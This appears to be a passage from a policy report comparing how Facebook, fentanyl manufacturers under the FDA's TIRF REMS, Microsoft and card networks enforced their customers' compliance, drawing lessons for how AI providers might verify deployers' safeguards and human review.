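The fourth rule would be useful in AI, because it doesn't let the supplier spare a customer that brings in a lot of revenue. The first would be weak on its own, since Cambridge Analytica had also signed a certification.

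Facebook's own software can fail too. In 2018 Facebook promised to stop sending an app new private data about anyone who hadn't used that app for 90 days. In June 2020 a Facebook engineer noticed that one route for requesting data skipped this check. If Anna had stopped using an app but her friend Ben still used it, the app could request Anna's data through Ben's login. Facebook reported the fault to the FTC about two weeks later. It could have found the fault much earlier by leaving a test account unused for three months and then requesting the account's data by every available route.

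### Fentanyl medicines

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) medicines are lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver a powerful opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for sudden pain in cancer patients who are *opioid-tolerant* because they already take other opioids around the clock. In someone who isn't opioid-tolerant, any dose could stop breathing.

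In December 2011 the FDA approved a joint safety programme for these drugs, called the TIRF REMS (Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy). The manufacturers ran it. As the FDA (2018) described in a briefing document, it worked like this for an ordinary pharmacy:

1. Doctors and pharmacies had to complete training and enrol before they could prescribe or dispense the drugs.
2. The doctor and patient signed an agreement about the risks, and the doctor had to send it in within 10 working days of the first prescription.
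3. The pharmacist entered each prescription into the pharmacy's computer, which contacted the programme's database to confirm that the requirements had been met.
4. The manufacturers surveyed doctors, pharmacists and patients, and reported to the FDA at least once a year.

The electronic check in the third step could block a prescription from a doctor who hadn't enrolled, but it didn't establish whether the patient was opioid-tolerant. A provider that looks up reviewers' licences faces the same limit.

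Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), studied 4,877 pages of documents that they had obtained from the FDA under freedom-of-information law. The manufacturers' different kinds of evidence gave very different impressions:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey of prescribers after 12 months | 87% knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance |
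| Reports of non-compliance, from the 24-month report onwards | No case of a prescription to such a patient |
| Prescription records, in the 48-month report | 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant |

Only about 6% of the doctors contacted took part in the surveys, which measured what doctors knew rather than what they did. For a time, the surveys also included questions about doctors' own practice. At 48 months, 34% said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, a use the FDA had not approved. The next survey replaced that question with one about which uses the FDA had approved.

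The manufacturers looked for violations mainly in call-centre reports, the programme's own database and reports from companies and others. A doctor who prescribed unsafely had little reason to report it. The prescription records were more informative because pharmacies create them anyway, for purposes such as getting paid.

The 51% is uncertain. The FDA's briefing document gives a figure of up to 42% for the 48-month analysis, perhaps because it counted only patients starting treatment. Prescription records can also miss opioids received elsewhere, such as in hospital, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. But when each manufacturer repeated the analysis for its own product, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, while the non-compliance reports contained no cases.

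Pharmacies' compliance depended on self-reporting too. In the year to October 2017, ordinary pharmacies reported only nine events in which they had bypassed the electronic check or dispensed a drug after the system rejected the prescription. Some integrated health systems used phone or fax instead of the electronic check. Two of them filled more than half of their prescriptions for these drugs without authorisation, though they handled few prescriptions overall.

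The FDA asked for the analysis of prescription records only after the manufacturers' third annual report. The agency later concluded that the programme wasn't meeting its overall goal, but Rollman and colleagues found no report of the programme removing any doctor for unsuitable prescribing.

The FDA had weakened the doctors' declarations in November 2013. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant," which an inspector could check against the patient's records. After doctors and manufacturers complained that this restricted medical judgement, the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor *understood* which patients count as tolerant. A doctor could truthfully sign that and still prescribe the drug to a patient who was not. For this reason, a provider should ask a deployer to declare who reviews its recommendations and when, rather than that it understands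 the importance of human review.

The programme may still have done some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (2019) found that before it began, 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. When the programme started, the share fell to roughly 23%, a relative drop of 22.5%, and it continued to fall. The evidence on total prescribing is mixed. Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019) reports that prescriptions dropped in the first year and then rose almost to their earlier level, but the FDA's national estimates fell every year, from 167,000 prescriptions in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017.

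In March 2019, seven years after the TIRF REMS programme launched, the FDA said it would require doctors to document patients' opioid tolerance (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*).

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and require customers of its AI services to have safeguards such as human oversight and access controls. In May 2025, after press reports and employee complaints about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a review of its work for Israel's defence ministry. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms.

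Microsoft warned that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. However, the violation that emerged next involved Microsoft's own cloud, Azure.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit had used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), the allegation covered millions of calls a day. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

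The investigators used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, and didn't read the customer's files. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft probably had many of these records during the first review. The Guardian's report gave the investigators a specific allegation to test, which may have mattered as much as any new access to evidence.

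Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A shareholder proposal from the US advocacy group IPJC (2026) was more critical, stressing that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own human rights checks, had identified the misuse. Both points are fair. Microsoft had good reasons not to read a customer's files, but its first review had reported no violations even though it couldn't rule them out.

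Losing access may not have ended the surveillance. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), Microsoft promises better reviews before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of how it applies its policies, and more guidance for employees. Employees can also report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. These steps should help Microsoft identify risky contracts, but they don't let it see more of what customers store.

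Outsiders can't easily judge the investigation either. In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to release its findings, but the June summary covers them in a few paragraphs. In December, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that two advocacy groups had filed another complaint. They say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app used by Palestinians. This is only an allegation, and it again depends on someone with inside information.

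### Shops that accept payment cards

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require every shop that accepts their cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers and regularly testing systems for weaknesses. The card companies make the bank that processes a shop's payments responsible for the shop's compliance, and rarely deal with shops directly. They can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop.

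The checks depend on the merchant's size. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year needs an annual report, normally from an outside assessor it hires. Most smaller merchants certify themselves by filling in a questionnaire about their own security. Many merchants with systems connected to the internet also need a remote scan by an approved company every three months.

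Passing the yearly assessment doesn't mean that a company stays compliant. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) uses draft assessments from several months before the final one. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment:

| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
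| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Between 2019 and 2023 the share of fully compliant organisations (first column) halved, yet the average organisation was missing fewer controls (second column). A company fails the first measure if it is missing a single control, however minor. Verizon also thinks that companies were busy in 2023 preparing for a new version of the standard.

The 2023 percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant. If the sample were random, the true share of fully compliant organisations could be from about 8% to 25%. The percentages also provide little evidence about small shops that only fill in a questionnaire.

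Verizon has a commercial interest in these figures. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* describes Verizon's assessment service as one of the largest in the field, and Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* (2024) presents low compliance figures beside an invitation to contact the company. The figures may be accurate, but there is little to compare them with. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, says in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that it plays no part in enforcement and can't see Verizon's survey results.

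Verizon has also found that no organisation it investigated after a data breach was fully compliant at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because many companies without a breach aren't fully compliant either, and an investigator who knows a breach occurred will look harder for a missing control.

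The gap between yearly assessments would matter even more for AI, because a deployer can switch off a filter in minutes.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Supplier's access to evidence | Supplier's incentive to look | Penalty for the customer | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Saw requests for data, but not how developers used the data | Weak until the scandal, because apps attracted users | Loss of access | Journalists, helped by a former employee of the customer |
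| Fentanyl medicines | Enrolment data; prescription records on request | Weak, because manufacturers earned money from each prescription | Removal from the programme, with no reported case for unsuitable prescribing | The manufacturers, after the FDA requested an analysis |
| Microsoft | Business records, but not the customer's files | Mixed: a large customer, but pressure from staff and the public | Loss of some services | Journalists, with sources outside Microsoft |
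| Payment cards | Assessors' reports, questionnaires and scans | Mixed: banks earn fees from shops but risk fines | Fines or loss of card payments | Assessors hired by the shop, or investigators after a breach |

In the first three cases, the supplier's routine checks missed the main problem. But these cases aren't a random sample, because violations rarely make the news when the supplier catches them quietly or nobody discovers them.

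The incentives are similar to those in AI. Suppliers earned money from the customers they had to check, and TD Bank saved money by not monitoring most of its transactions. Penalties didn't always solve this. The FTC's 2012 order legally required Facebook to manage the risks from app developers, but Facebook still accepted Cambridge Analytica's word three years later.

Card companies share a single standard, so a shop can't escape it by changing banks or by accepting Visa instead of Mastercard. AI providers lack this advantage because each writes its own usage policy.

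### What is different about AI products

AI providers can test many of their customers' products remotely, because anyone can send a harmful request to a public chatbot and see whether it answers. Facebook, by contrast, couldn't search Cambridge Analytica's computers, and drug manufacturers couldn't pose as thousands of patients. In the study of custom GPTs, the model fees for five requests were about 1.3 cents. At that price, a provider could send 20 requests a month to each of 100,000 products for about $62,000 a year.

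Setting up the tests would cost more than the model fees, because many products need their own account or subscription, and hiring and insurance software isn't open to the public. The card industry's remote scans have a similar limit. They can find a weakness in a shop's website but can't detect whether employees write card numbers on paper.

A provider also has more evidence about its customers than Facebook had after data left its servers, because customers keep sending requests for as long as they use the model. Data-retention limits may prevent the provider from storing these requests, but Microsoft's second review showed that business records can be useful even when nobody reads the content. For example, a provider could check a complaint about an unreviewed hiring tool against the number of requests, the billing records and its sales staff's emails about the product.

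Human review is as hard to confirm from a distance as opioid tolerance was in the fentanyl programme. A provider could do what the FDA eventually did and ask for records that people create for another purpose. If a clinic bills an insurer each time a doctor reviews a model's advice, the insurer's records should show roughly as many reviews as the model made recommendations. For hiring tools, the employer's timesheets could show whether any recruiters were working when the software rejected applicants.

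The deployer's employees may know more than any of these records show. A former employee helped expose Cambridge Analytica. Similarly, a recruiter whose manager tells her to approve every ranking knows that the rankings aren't really being reviewed. Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel is for its own staff. A provider could open a similar channel to employees of its deployers and of their customers, and require deployers to tell reviewers about it.
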